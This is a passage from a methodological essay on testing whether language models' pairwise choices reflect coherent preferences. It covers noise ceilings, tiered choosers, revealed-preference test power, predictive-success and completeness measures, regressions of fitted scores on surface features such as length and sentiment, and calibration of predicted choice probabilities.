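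Suppose the gaps between randomly paired outcomes follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation is three times that of the noise. The majority answer to each pair then averages about 90 per cent of the 20 answers, close to the 90.3 per cent that Mazeika and colleagues report for GPT-4o. The true scores would predict about 97 per cent of this chooser's majority answers, with ties counted as half right. GPT-4o's accuracy was 92.0 per cent, so by this rough estimate sampling noise explains about three of the eight percentage points separating it from 100 per cent. Errors in the fitted scores would explain some of the rest, as would a test set with more near-ties than a random one.

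In a noisier simulated chooser, the gaps between options' scores vary only as much as the noise. Its choice probabilities are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the majority answer averages 76 per cent of the answers. Even the true scores predict only about 91 per cent of majorities, so that is the most that can be expected for this chooser. The same accuracy for a chooser as decisive as GPT-4o would mean that a single ordering misses something about its preferences.

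### Sorting outcomes into tiers

The five-class sorter described earlier answers at random within a class. Suppose instead that a chooser has k equal tiers, and that its answers within a tier are arbitrary but consistent, as if it had tossed a coin once for each pair and kept the result. With five tiers, catastrophes might be at the bottom, small gifts somewhere in between, and great benefits at the top. Among the small gifts, the chooser might always take the kayak over the mug, the mug over the parrot, and the parrot over the kayak.

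Two random outcomes fall in the same tier with a probability of about 1/k, and the fixed answers within a tier are no easier to predict on held-out pairs than random ones. If there are enough comparisons to separate the tiers, the calculation that gave 90 per cent for five classes becomes

(1 − 1/k) + 1/(2k) = 1 − 1/(2k).

Cycles can occur only within a tier. If a triad spans two tiers, the outcome in a different tier from the other two either beats both or loses to both, and if it spans three, the tiers rank all three outcomes. The chance that all three fall in one tier is about 1/k², and a quarter of those triads are cyclic, so the cycle rate is about 0.25/k².

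| Tiers | Accuracy on random pairs | Cyclic triads | Accuracy on pairs at most 10 places apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 1.6% | 52% |
| 5 | 90% | 1% | 52% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.25% | 55% |

The five-tier chooser does well on all the statistics that Mazeika and colleagues use. Its accuracy is 90 per cent, only about 1 per cent of its triads are cyclic, and its average confidence is 100 per cent because it never changes an answer. But 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triads, so a 1 per cent rate means about 200,000 cycles, all of them between outcomes of similar value. A coarse ordering can therefore produce both high accuracy and a low cycle rate. Even a chooser with only four tiers would pass a fixed accuracy threshold of 85 per cent.

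The last column of the table shows a test that exposes this. The researcher ranks the 500 outcomes by their fitted scores and measures accuracy only on held-out pairs at most ten places apart. Most of these pairs lie within a tier, where the fitted scores predict choices no better than chance, so accuracy falls to between 52 and 55 per cent. Researchers should report this figure alongside overall accuracy, not in place of it, because any noisy chooser would look incoherent if tested only on near-ties.

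The noise ceiling for the close pairs distinguishes the two cases. A noisy chooser with a fine ordering also scores badly on these pairs, but its ceiling is low too, because its majority answers change when the researcher repeats the questions. The tier chooser gives the same answers every time, so its ceiling is 100 per cent. The gap between that ceiling and its accuracy of 52 per cent shows that it has stable preferences that no ordering captures. The sorter that answers at random within a class has a ceiling near 50 per cent on these pairs because it is indifferent within each class, which coherent preferences allow.

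### The power of a consistency test

Economists have long had a similar problem when testing whether shoppers' choices are consistent. If someone buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, economists infer that she prefers the first. If her purchases rank basket A above B, B above C, and C strictly above A, she has violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference, and no utility function can explain her choices. Many shoppers pass this test, but some versions of it are so easy that almost anyone would pass.

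Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed measuring how often a test detects someone who chooses at random. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, describe the method and apply it to two experiments. A simulated shopper picks a random point on each budget line (the combinations she can just afford). The power of the test is the share of simulated shoppers who violate the axiom being tested. In an experiment on sharing money, 75 per cent of simulated shoppers violated it, against 9 per cent of real participants. In an experiment on gambles, which used more budget lines, the figures were 91 per cent for simulated shoppers and 44 per cent for real participants.

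If the budget lines never cross, no set of choices can violate the axiom, so the test has no power. The chain of 499 comparisons from the previous section has the same flaw.

Andreoni and colleagues object that a uniformly random shopper may be too unlike a real one. Budget lines can cross where people rarely choose, and then the test can detect random shoppers but has little power to detect real ones who don't maximize utility. They suggest drawing the simulated choices from those that participants made. In one of their two-budget examples, random shoppers violate the axiom about 12 per cent of the time. Simulated shoppers who mix two participants' choices violate it 25 per cent of the time for one set of choices and never for another.

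For language models, the tier chooser is a more realistic null model than the coin tosser. In 100 randomly drawn triads, a coin tosser is practically certain to show at least one cycle, while a chooser with five tiers has a 63 per cent chance of showing one and a chooser with ten tiers has a 22 per cent chance. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a cycle, a researcher needs about 300 triads for five tiers and 1,200 for ten, but far fewer if she draws them from outcomes with similar scores.

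### Predictive success

A theory that allows nearly everything will nearly always be right. Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, which came out as a journal article in 1991, deals with this by subtraction. It applies to theories that predict a set of possible results instead of a single one. The measure is

m = r − a,

where r is the hit rate (the share of observations that fall inside the predicted set) and a is the area (the share of all possible results that the set covers).

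Transitivity allows six of the eight possible choice patterns for a triad, so its area, the share of patterns it allows, is 0.75. The score is the hit rate minus this area. A chooser who tosses a coin satisfies transitivity on 75 per cent of triads on average and scores 0. The five-tier chooser satisfies it on 99 per cent but scores only 0.24, out of a maximum of 0.25.

A much stricter theory predicts that all three answers in a held-out triad will match the ranking fitted beforehand. It allows only one of the eight possible answer patterns, so its area is 0.125. For the five-tier chooser, 48 per cent of triads span three tiers, and all of these match. Another 48 per cent have two outcomes in one tier, and half of these match. The remaining 4 per cent lie in one tier, and one in eight of these matches. The overall hit rate is 72.5 per cent, and subtracting the area gives a predictive success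 of 0.60. The stricter theory therefore has much higher predictive success than the weaker one, despite its lower hit rate.

Selten also considers two other corrections for area, r/a and (r − a)/(1 − a), which earlier researchers had used. The second reverses the order, giving transitivity 0.96 and the fitted ranking 0.69. Selten shows that r − a is the only measure that satisfies a set of plausible axioms, up to transformations that preserve the order. It is also more useful here, because finding few cycles rules out only a quarter of the possible patterns.

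### Completeness

Selten's measure corrects for how much a theory allows but not for noise. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, take noise into account as well. They point out that 55 per cent accuracy would be a striking success for predicting whether a stock will rise and very poor for predicting the movement of the Earth. They define the completeness of a model as

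(baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error),

which is the share of the avoidable error that the model removes. The baseline is a naive rule, such as a random guess. Cumulative Prospect Theory, a leading account of how people value gambles, was 95 per cent complete on their data, although its mean squared error was 67.38. Their best model of how people try to produce random sequences was only 24 per cent complete.

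The lowest possible error is estimated with a lookup table like the one that predicted repeat answers in the previous section. The table needs many answers per pair, and 20 are too few when a pair is nearly tied. It then makes avoidable mistakes, so the estimated lowest error is too high and the fitted model looks more complete than it is.

The numbers in the next table are invented. Suppose a fitted utility model correctly predicts 91 per cent of random held-out pairs and the noise ceiling is 96 per cent. With a coin toss as the baseline, the error rates are 0.50 for the baseline, 0.09 for the model and 0.04 at the noise ceiling, so completeness is (0.50 − 0.09)/(0.50 − 0.04) = 0.41/0.46, or 89 per cent.

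| Test pairs | Baseline | Baseline accuracy | Fitted model | Noise ceiling | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Coin toss | 50% | 91% | 96% | 89% |
| Random | Another model's scores | 74% | 91% | 96% | 77% |
| Random | Five tiers | 88% | 91% | 96% | 38% |
| Close | Coin toss | 50% | 58% | 72% | 36% |

The same fit can look nearly complete or mostly incomplete, depending on the claim under test. A coin toss is the right baseline for the claim that the model's choices aren't random. The five-tier baseline is fairer for the claim that the model orders outcomes finely, and against it the fitted scores remove little more than a third of the remaining error. Fudenberg and colleagues also warn that completeness depends on the cases a researcher tests, which explains the drop on close pairs.

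*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) concludes from the ratio that when a model is close to complete, trying new formulas on the same inputs is futile, and better predictions need new variables. When the score is low, as in the last two rows, a better formula might still help. The ratio is undefined for a chooser with no preferences, because the baseline error equals the lowest possible error, so a researcher has to check first that there is something to predict.

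### Restrictiveness

A model can also be complete because it is flexible enough to fit anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) tests for this by generating many random data sets and fitting the model to each. The model's restrictiveness is its error divided by that of a naive rule, averaged over the data sets. A model that fits every data set perfectly scores 0, and one that never beats the naive rule scores 1.

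The number of parameters doesn't determine how restrictive a model is. The version of Cumulative Prospect Theory tested has only three, yet it also fitted much of the random data well, so its near-perfect completeness is less impressive than it looks. Two models of how people play unfamiliar games had the same number of parameters but differed a good deal in restrictiveness, and the more restrictive one also fitted the real data better.

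The single-ordering model does well on this test when a researcher asks about enough pairs. When fitted to coin-toss answers, the ranking by wins from the previous section had an error rate of 0.475 if the researcher asked about every pair and 0.40 if she asked about 9,000. Dividing these by 0.50, the error rate of random guessing, gives a restrictiveness of 0.95 and 0.80. The paper uses squared-error and likelihood measures instead of error rates. For a chain of 499 pairs, the restrictiveness is 0.

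These figures depend on which random data sets count as plausible. Fudenberg and colleagues exclude those that break obvious rules, such as preferring more money to less. A researcher could likewise assume that any sensible chooser prefers great benefits to small gifts and small gifts to catastrophes, and generate only choosers that rank outcomes in five tiers but answer arbitrarily within each tier. A single ordering then matches every pair from different tiers and about 56 per cent of the pairs within a tier, which leaves an error of 0.088. Dividing that by 0.50 gives a restrictiveness of only about 0.18. A single ordering is therefore almost guaranteed to reach high accuracy on random pairs from such choosers.

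*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a harder standard. It scores a theory on the average of all the predictions it allows, not on the version that fits best. The claim that a language model has some ordering of 500 outcomes allows every ordering, so with equal weight on each, its predictions would be right half the time, the same as a coin toss. If a researcher predicted, before collecting any answers, that the model would rank human welfare above gifts to itself and larger gifts above smaller ones, that theory could score well or badly.

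## Testing whether length, wording or sentiment explains the fit

The chooser described earlier that always took the longer text was perfectly coherent, with character count as its utility function. The same holds for any rule f that gives each text a number, if the chooser always picks the text with the higher number. If it picks x over y and y over z, then f(x) > f(y) > f(z), so it also picks x over z. Given any two texts, it prefers the one with the higher number, or is indifferent if the numbers are equal. Its preferences are therefore complete and transitive, and f is its utility function. If a researcher asks about enough pairs, the fitted means will be in the same order as f and will predict every held-out choice except ties.

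The rule can count characters or cheerful words, find the largest number in the text, or use a fact from outside the text, such as a place's population. It can also combine these measures. A rule that adds three points for each cheerful word and subtracts one for every ten characters still gives each text a single score.

Some crude rules produce cycles because they compare two texts in a way that one number per text can't reproduce. For example, a chooser might take the longer text if the lengths differ by more than five characters, and otherwise the more cheerful one. Given texts of 20, 24 and 28 characters, with the shorter ones more cheerful, it picks the 20-character text over the 24, the 24 over the 28, and the 28 over the 20. A low cycle rate is therefore evidence against rules with thresholds, but not against simpler rules such as always choosing the longer text.

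Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had language models choose between two numbers, two first names or two fictional cities. They phrased the question in 50 ways and, for each phrasing, looked for the single ordering that contradicted the fewest answers. When they asked which of two numbers the model would "put first", only 0.2 per cent of answers contradicted the best ordering. When they asked which number it would "personally fancy", a third of answers did. The model had answered the "put first" question by numerical order, so the most coherent answers in the experiment came from a question that hardly concerned preference.

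### Why "always A" behaves differently

The choices of a rule that always answers "A" depend only on the order of the options. It picks a kayak over a mug when the kayak is Option A, and the mug when the two are swapped. No fixed pair of scores predicts both answers. If a researcher averages over both orders, every pair becomes a tie. If she asks about each pair once, in a random order, the answers look random and held-out accuracy is 50 per cent.

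The one exception is when she keeps the 500 outcomes in a list and always shows the one nearer the top as Option A. The "always A" chooser then always picks the outcome nearer the top, so list position works as f, and the fitted scores predict its choices perfectly. A researcher who forgot to shuffle the options would therefore find perfect coherence in a model that ignores the outcomes.

Averaging over both orders removes the effect of a position rule but not that of a length rule, because the longer text is longer in either position. In data that Blumer and colleagues collected, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first-listed name 82 per cent of the time, while GPT-5 Mini picked the first-listed city only 39 per cent of the time. They asked about every pair in both orders, so these position habits cancelled out, but the larger number still won between 70 and 79 per cent of pairs in all five models.

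### Regressing the scores on features

The cheapest check on text cues needs no new answers. The researcher takes the fitted means and regresses them on features of the texts:

μ = β₀ + β₁(length) + β₂(size of the largest number) + β₃(sentiment) + β₄(word frequency) + remainder.

Word frequency is how common the words are in ordinary writing, which matters if the model favours what is familiar. The regression gives R², the share of the variance in the scores that the features explain. The formula 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π from the discussion of reworded questions, with ρ as the square root of R², converts this into the share of pairs that the features put in the same order as the fitted scores. That share is about 60 per cent when the features explain 10 per cent of the variance, and 75 per cent when they explain half of it.

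The table below tests three features on six of the outcomes Mazeika and colleagues used. The character counts are real, but the other numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Characters | Cheerful minus gloomy words | How good the news is (1–10) | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global poverty rates decline by 10% | 35 | −2 | 8 | 2.0 |
| You receive $500,000 | 20 | 0 | 9 | 1.2 |
| A famous athlete sets a new world record | 40 | 1 | 7 | 0.3 |
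| You receive a kayak | 19 | 0 | 6 | 0.1 |
| You receive $10 | 15 | 0 | 5 | −0.4 |
| An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation | 52 | −1 | 1 | −3.0 |

The six outcomes form 15 pairs, and length agrees with the fitted scores on 8 of them, which is about chance. Without the asteroid, it agrees on 8 of 10, so a cue can look useless or strong depending on which outcomes are listed. The sentiment word count gets six pairs right, gets six wrong and ties on three, largely because it counts "poverty" and "decline" as gloomy words in a piece of good news. The rating of how good the news is gets 14 pairs right, but a rater has to understand each sentence to give that rating, so it's doubtful that the rating measures a surface cue.

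Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, ran a regression of this kind on film preferences. They gave eight models pairs of film titles with release years, asked which film the model preferred, and collected 20,000 answers per model. Their 200 films included 80 that critics admire but that never reached the list of top-grossing films, 80 box-office successes that critics had passed over, and 40 with both kinds of success. When a film with only critical acclaim was paired with one with only box-office success, the models chose the critically acclaimed film 66 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

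They fitted Bradley–Terry scores and regressed them on features of the films. The three groups alone explained 27 per cent of the variance. Adding the film's era raised this to 30 per cent, then adding its number of IMDb votes raised it to 40.5 per cent, and adding its average IMDb rating raised it to 54 per cent. By the arcsine formula, a regression that explains 54 per cent of the variance orders about 76 per cent of random pairs the same way as the fitted scores, using seven coefficients instead of 200 free scores.

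The total is easier to trust than the individual coefficients. In the regression with groups alone, films admired only by critics scored 0.22 standard deviations below films with both kinds of success. When Jee and Shaw added vote counts, the estimate for the same group changed to 0.64 above. Films with both kinds of success have about 47 times as many votes, so the regression can't properly estimate the effect of critics' approval without controlling for fame.

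Blumer and colleagues used matched pairs to check their regression coefficients. They fitted the regression to choices between random pairs, then built new pairs that differed in one feature and were as similar as possible in the others. The regression's predictions correlated with the new win rates at 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names. The matched pairs also showed that raw win rates can mislead. In the random pairs, multiples of ten won between 37 and 52 per cent of the time, depending on the model, which looks like indifference or mild dislike. In the matched pairs, being a multiple of ten raised the win rate by 31 to 35 per cent from a baseline of one half. Numbers that end in zero usually have low digit sums, and most of the models favoured high digit sums, which may have hidden the effect.

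### Predicting choices from features alone

A researcher can also skip the fitted scores and predict the choices directly from the features:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−D), where D = β₁(f₁(x) − f₁(y)) + β₂(f₂(x) − f₂(y)) + …

and f₁, f₂ and so on are the features. Each feature multiplies the odds. If greater length multiplies the odds by 1.5 and a cheerful word multiplies them by 2, a text with both advantages has odds of 3 to 1, or a 75 per cent chance. The researcher fits this model on the same pairs as the free scores and tests both on the same held-out pairs.

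In the invented example from the discussion of completeness, the free scores reached 91 per cent accuracy and the noise ceiling was 96 per cent. If the features alone reach 82 per cent, the free scores remove (0.18 − 0.09)/(0.18 − 0.04), or 64 per cent, of the avoidable error that the features leave. If the features reach 90 per cent, that share falls to 17 per cent, and the free scores add almost nothing to the features' predictions.

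The gap between the two models is an upper limit on what the content of the outcomes contributes, because the free scores also capture any cue the researcher didn't measure. But if she keeps adding features, the baseline eventually captures content as well as cues. A text encoder like the one Gilg and colleagues used, for example, captures an outcome's topic, which is part of its content. The fairest baseline uses a short list of features that a program could compute without understanding the sentence. Mazeika and colleagues report no such baseline for GPT-4o.

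### Rewording the outcomes

Features that correlate with the scores may not cause the choices. A researcher can test whether they do by rewording an outcome without changing its meaning. For example, "You receive a kayak" has 19 characters, and "A kayak, a small boat for one paddler, is now yours to keep" has 59. Given the longer wording, a chooser that goes by length would move the kayak from second last to first in the table above, ahead of the asteroid, while one that goes by content would leave it roughly where it was.

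Mazeika and colleagues found high correlations in five stability checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but they show the correlations only as heatmaps, with no summary number for each check. The few numbers in their text come from related checks. When they changed the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, the fitted means stayed correlated above 0.99. They also tracked seven outcomes at ten points in a growing software task, and the trend lines for GPT-4o mini's scores had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07.

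| What they varied | Cues this would expose | Cues that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Language (English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian, Spanish) | Spelling, alphabetical order, sound | Sentiment, quantities, most differences in length |
| Capitals, punctuation, spacing, typos | Exact characters | Length, sentiment, quantities |
| The question ("prefer" or "select") | Reactions to one verb | Every cue in the outcomes |
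| Option labels ("A" and "B", "Red" and "Blue", "1" and "2") | Liking for a letter | Every cue in the outcomes |
| Software code and logs before the question | Dependence on a bare prompt | Every cue in the outcomes |

Changing the question, the labels or the context doesn't change the outcome texts, so a model that looked only at those texts would get the same scores every time. Translation is the strongest of the five checks because it rules out habits tied to English spelling. But a cheerful sentence is usually still cheerful in Korean, "$500,000" is still the larger sum, and the asteroid sentence is probably still longer than the kayak sentence. So a preference for happy news, big numbers or long sentences would still produce high correlations.

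The random scores that Mazeika and colleagues used as a baseline are easy to beat, since two unrelated sets of 500 scores have a correlation within about 0.09 of zero in 95 per cent of cases. Random orderings are a sensible null model, though, for estimating how often an arbitrary preference would favour larger numbers or newer names by chance. Blumer and colleagues generated 25,000 of them for each kind of item to estimate this.

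A better comparison would remove the cues before measuring stability, by regressing each version's scores on the features and correlating the remainders. Suppose that two versions correlate at 0.95 and that the features explain the same 90 per cent of the variance in each. The shared cues then account for 0.90 of the 0.95, which leaves a covariance of 0.05 between remainders that each have a variance of 0.10, so the remainders correlate at only 0.5. If the features explain half of the variance, the remainders correlate at 0.9, but the heatmap could look the same in both cases.

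Mazeika and colleagues tried framings that were close to synonyms, and other research also found that synonyms matter little when the items differ clearly. In the film study, Jee and Shaw asked four of the larger models which film they "prefer", "like more" or find "closer to your taste". The rankings had average rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.88, about the same as the 0.83 to 0.93 they got across all eight models by repeating a single wording. When they asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, the correlation with the other rankings dropped to about 0.3.

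A model isn't inconsistent if its preferences change with the context, but such changes limit what a stable ranking can show about the model as a whole. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose the premium product 248 per cent more often when the purchase was described as a special treat rather than a normal one. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found that the deployment context changed which countries models preferred, although software logs had hardly affected the scores that Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

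### Setting the cue against the content

In most lists of outcomes, cues and content point the same way, because good events are usually described in cheerful words. Accuracy then depends on how often the two agree. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) shows this in models that judge which of two answers about an image is correct. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32 per cent of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65 per cent of the time. A judge that always chose the more informative answer, without looking at the image, would have scored 68 per cent. When the researchers balanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time, the judges' accuracy fell to slightly above chance, and the judge that never looked would have scored 50 per cent.

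Preferences have no correct answers, so a researcher needs pairs in which the content clearly favours one side and the cue favours the other. In one possible design, each pair sets a kind event against an unkind one, and the wording of each can be warm or cold. Let a be the weight of the content and b the weight of the wording, both in log-odds. The chooser picks the kind event with log-odds of a + b when the wording agrees with the content and a − b when it conflicts. Here are three invented choosers:

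| Chooser | Wording agrees | Wording conflicts | Same wording, different event | Same event, different wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly content | 98% | 90% | 95% | 70% |
| Both equally | 98% | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| Mostly wording | 98% | 10% | 70% | 95% |

On an ordinary list, all three look alike, with 98 per cent of choices going to the kind event in kind words. Only the conflicting pairs distinguish them. The last two columns are calculated from the same weights, so the researcher can compare them with fresh answers to test whether the effects of content and wording simply add together.

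In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested whether models would follow a cue even when doing so lowered their payoff. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. They also told the models that people had preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and gave three similar examples. The currencies swapped roles in half of the sessions. Each model then chose between a lottery that paid ten Tenits or ten Tanas with equal chances and a certain payment of 10, 8 or 5 in one of the currencies. Since a Tenit is worth a Tana, a certain 8 is worth a fifth less than the lottery, and a certain 5 is worth half as much.

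Both models took the certain payment much more often when it came in the currency people were said to like. The effect shrank as the price rose, most of all at 5. The choices therefore depended on both the label and the amount, like those of the chooser in the table that weighs both. Because a model might reasonably assume that people had some reason for liking Tenits, Yechiam and Tarabeih ran a second version in which people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the two currencies were worth the same. The models still leaned toward the currency people had chosen.

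Length can also outweigh content. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 200 questions about photographs of birds in which the correct option was short and a wrong one was long. The researchers decoded the model's leaning after each layer and found that it favoured the long wrong option from layer 14 onwards, well before layer 24, when the typical answer settled. They conclude that models use length as a sign of confidence when the options are hard to tell apart. Preferences may not show this bias, since Blumer and colleagues found that length hardly affected choices between first names (the longer name was chosen 48 to 56 per cent of the time) and that models tended to avoid long city names.

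Adding a cue to a text is easier than rewriting it. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), a model chose between two passages that human judges had found equally relevant to a search. The researchers then put the date 1980/01/01 in front of the passage it had picked and 2025/01/01 in front of the other, and asked again. Any reversals then measure the model's preference for the newer date. But if a model's answers vary between attempts, some choices will reverse even without dates, so the design also needs a repeat with no dates added.

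### Changing the content and keeping the wording

The opposite test changes the outcome but keeps the wording nearly the same. "Global poverty increases by 10%" and "Global poverty decreases by 10%" have the same number of characters and differ by one word, so a chooser that scores them alike isn't responding to what they describe. *Incoherent Values?* uses a similar method in its graded sets, whose members differ mainly in how strong the benefit is.

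This test matters most for outcomes that contain numbers. In choices collected by Blumer and colleagues, models favour larger numbers even when the numbers appear alone and refer to nothing, so number size could account for some of the high accuracy that Zhou and Ackerman report on outcomes about saving people. Questions about deaths would separate the two explanations. A model that values lives should prefer "1,000 people are saved" to "10 people are saved" and "10 people die" to "1,000 people die", while a model that favours larger numbers would pick 1,000 both times.

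A researcher can also reverse the question. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) gives a template for changing one word so that the answer should flip, for example by replacing "prefer" with "avoid". If the model picks the same outcome both times, some feature of the text is driving the choice regardless of the question. The test misses features that the model treats as signs of quality. A model that treats longer texts as better will prefer the long text and avoid the short one, so its answers will flip even though they depend on length.

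### Where a cue ends and a preference begins

If a model passes most of these tests, and the one feature that predicts its choices is how kind each outcome sounds, it may be following a heuristic or acting on a value. Which it is depends partly on what the model chooses when the wording makes an outcome sound kinder or harsher than it is.

The best argument for calling a preference for positive sentiment a heuristic is that a description can sound more pleasant than the event. "Forty elderly tenants get a fresh start somewhere new" and "Bailiffs evict forty elderly tenants" could describe the same event. A model that ranks the first far above the second is responding to the description, and anyone who writes the descriptions can steer its choices. Such a preference would also give little guidance when the model is acting and nobody has described the consequences in advance. Chat models learn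 from people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like pleasant replies, so a model could come to prefer pleasant sentences without having any preference about the events they describe.

There is an argument for calling the preference a value even though the model has only words to go on. People also learn about most distant events from descriptions, and the wording sways their choices too, but we don't conclude that they have no values. Kindness is also a property of events as well as of sentences. If a model prefers the kinder outcome in seven languages, in flat official prose, and when the unkind outcome is described warmly, then "sounds kinder" no longer describes its preference well. A person who always did the kindest thing would be just as easy to predict from a single feature, and a regression that predicted their choices from kindness would identify their value, not show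 that they had none. The same problem applies to the rating of how good the news is. Rating the news requires understanding it, so the rating's success as a predictor can't show that the model lacks understanding.

A high score for a features-only model undermines the strong reading only if the model uses features that nobody would call reasons, such as character count or alphabetical order. Prestige is a harder case. Jee and Shaw make no claim about whether the models have taste, and to test this they suggest hiding the titles and release years or supplying plot summaries. If the models still favoured the films that critics admire, they would be responding to something in the films that critics also respond to, but if the preference disappeared, they would have been repeating the films' reputations.

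## Checking the predicted choice probabilities

Accuracy checks only which outcome in each pair has the higher fitted score. Suppose a language model picks the kayak over the mug in 14 of 20 answers, and the favourite in many other pairs wins just as often. One fit predicts 0.70 for all of these pairs and another predicts 0.99. Both score the favourite higher in every pair, so both have an accuracy of 100 per cent, but their log losses are 0.61 and 1.39. The second fit puts the outcomes in each pair 4.6 Bradley–Terry units apart, while the answers support a gap of 0.85.

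A fit is calibrated if outcomes with a predicted probability of 0.70 are chosen in about 70 per cent of answers. *How AI Systems Think About Education* fitted its model by minimizing the difference between predicted and observed probabilities, but then judged the fit by its accuracy at a threshold of one half. Its ten answers per pair would have been enough to check the probabilities as well.

### Drawing a reliability curve

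The researcher takes randomly chosen held-out pairs and writes each with the predicted winner first, so that all predictions lie between 0.5 and 1. Putting the observed winner first would bias the check, since even with a fair coin, the side that comes up more often gets about 59 per cent of 20 tosses on average. She then groups the pairs by predicted probability and plots each group's average prediction against its average observed frequency. The result is a reliability curve, which follows the diagonal if the fit is calibrated.

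Even a perfect fit will miss the diagonal slightly, because the frequencies come from a limited number of answers. If a group has n pairs with K answers each and the prediction is p, the standard error of its observed frequency is √(p(1 − p)/(nK)). Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs and 20 answers per pair:

| Predicted probability | Pairs | Average prediction | Observed frequency | Standard error |
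|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.60 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.011 |
| 0.60–0.70 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.011 |
| 0.70–0.80 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.008 |
| 0.80–0.90 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.006 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 450 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.002 |

The expected calibration error is the average distance between the last prediction and frequency columns, weighted by the number of pairs in each row. Here it is 0.08, while a perfect fit would score about 0.004 from sampling noise alone. The researcher should also report log loss, because a fit can be well calibrated but useless for predicting choices. For example, if the order within each pair is random, always predicting a probability of one half gives a calibration error of almost zero.

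The comparison has to use observed frequencies, not majority answers. If the true probability of choosing an option is 0.6, that option wins the majority of 20 answers about 81 per cent of the time (counting ties as half), so a perfect prediction of 0.6 would look far too cautious when checked against majority answers. In *DualEval* (2026), for example, a method for rating language models and test questions together, the predicted preference probabilities for held-out pairs had a calibration error of 0.01 to 0.03 against target probabilities. Rounding the same targets to wins and losses raised the error to between 0.07 and 0.16.

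### Reading the shape of the curve

The fit in the table is overconfident by the same factor in all five groups. Multiplying its utility gaps by 0.6 would make the predicted probabilities match the observed choice rates in each group, without changing the ranking or the accuracy. The researcher should estimate this multiplier on pairs that she doesn't use for the final test.

In a plot of observed choice frequencies against predicted probabilities from 0 to 1, an overconfident fit gives a curve that is too flat in the middle, and an overly cautious fit gives one that is too steep. The steep curve looks like an S because frequencies can't go below 0 or above 1, so it flattens at both ends. If the favourite wins 90 per cent of answers when the fit predicts 0.75, the observed log-odds are 2.2 and the fitted gap is 1.1, so the fitted gaps need doubling.

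If the curve crosses the diagonal somewhere between one half and 1, no single multiplier can straighten it. One possible cause is that the chooser answers some questions at random, whatever the outcomes are. Chawla and colleagues allow for this with a Bradley–Terry model that includes a coin toss:

P(x over y) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^−(θx − θy)),

where α is the share of answers decided by the toss. If α is 0.1, no outcome can win more than 95 per cent of answers, however large its advantage. This also keeps the log loss finite, since the fit never gives any answer a probability below 0.05. Chawla and colleagues justify the coin toss by saying that language models treat difficult choices as toss-ups, although their formula applies the same α to easy pairs.

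A calibration curve can also follow the diagonal when the predictions are right on average but often wrong for individual pairs. If every pair in a group has a true probability of 0.75, as predicted, frequencies based on 20 answers should vary with a standard deviation of about 0.10. If the observed standard deviation is 0.20, sampling noise explains only a quarter of the variance, so the true probabilities must also vary around the prediction, with a standard deviation of about 0.17.

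### Answers that never change

Large language models often answer a question the same way every time, as GPT-5.1 did on most pairs in the education study. This makes it hard to estimate the gap between two outcomes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of 20 identical answers is 0.38 if the gap is 3, 0.87 if it is 5 and 0.999 if it is 10. The chance keeps rising as the gap grows, so no single value fits best.

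Other comparisons can still limit the gap, for example if both outcomes sometimes lose to a third. But if every gift beats every catastrophe in every answer, the fit keeps improving as the gap between the two groups widens. The Thurstonian model can also improve the fit by shrinking the variances.

Researchers usually prevent this by regularizing the fit, which means penalizing large scores. One common method subtracts λ times the sum of the squared scores from the log-likelihood. For two outcomes and 20 unanimous answers, the results depend heavily on λ:

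| Penalty λ | Fitted gap | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.8 | 0.997 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.89 |

The answers don't determine which gap is right. A chooser with a true probability of 0.86 gives 20 identical answers about one time in 20, so unanimity is compatible with any gap above about 1.8, or above about 1.1 with ten answers per pair. Stopping the fitting program after a fixed number of steps also produces finite gaps, but their size depends on the number of steps. A sensible way to choose λ is to try several values and keep the one with the lowest log loss on pairs reserved for that purpose.

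### Temperature and the unit of utility

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or word fragment) a score called a logit. Sampling divides these scores by a temperature τ before converting them to probabilities. If the logit of "A" exceeds that of "B" by d, and the model considers only these two answers, it picks "A" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/τ)). For d = 1, this is 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.62 at 2. A Bradley–Terry fit to answers at temperature 0.5 would therefore give gaps between options twice as large as those from a fit at temperature 1, even though the model is the same.

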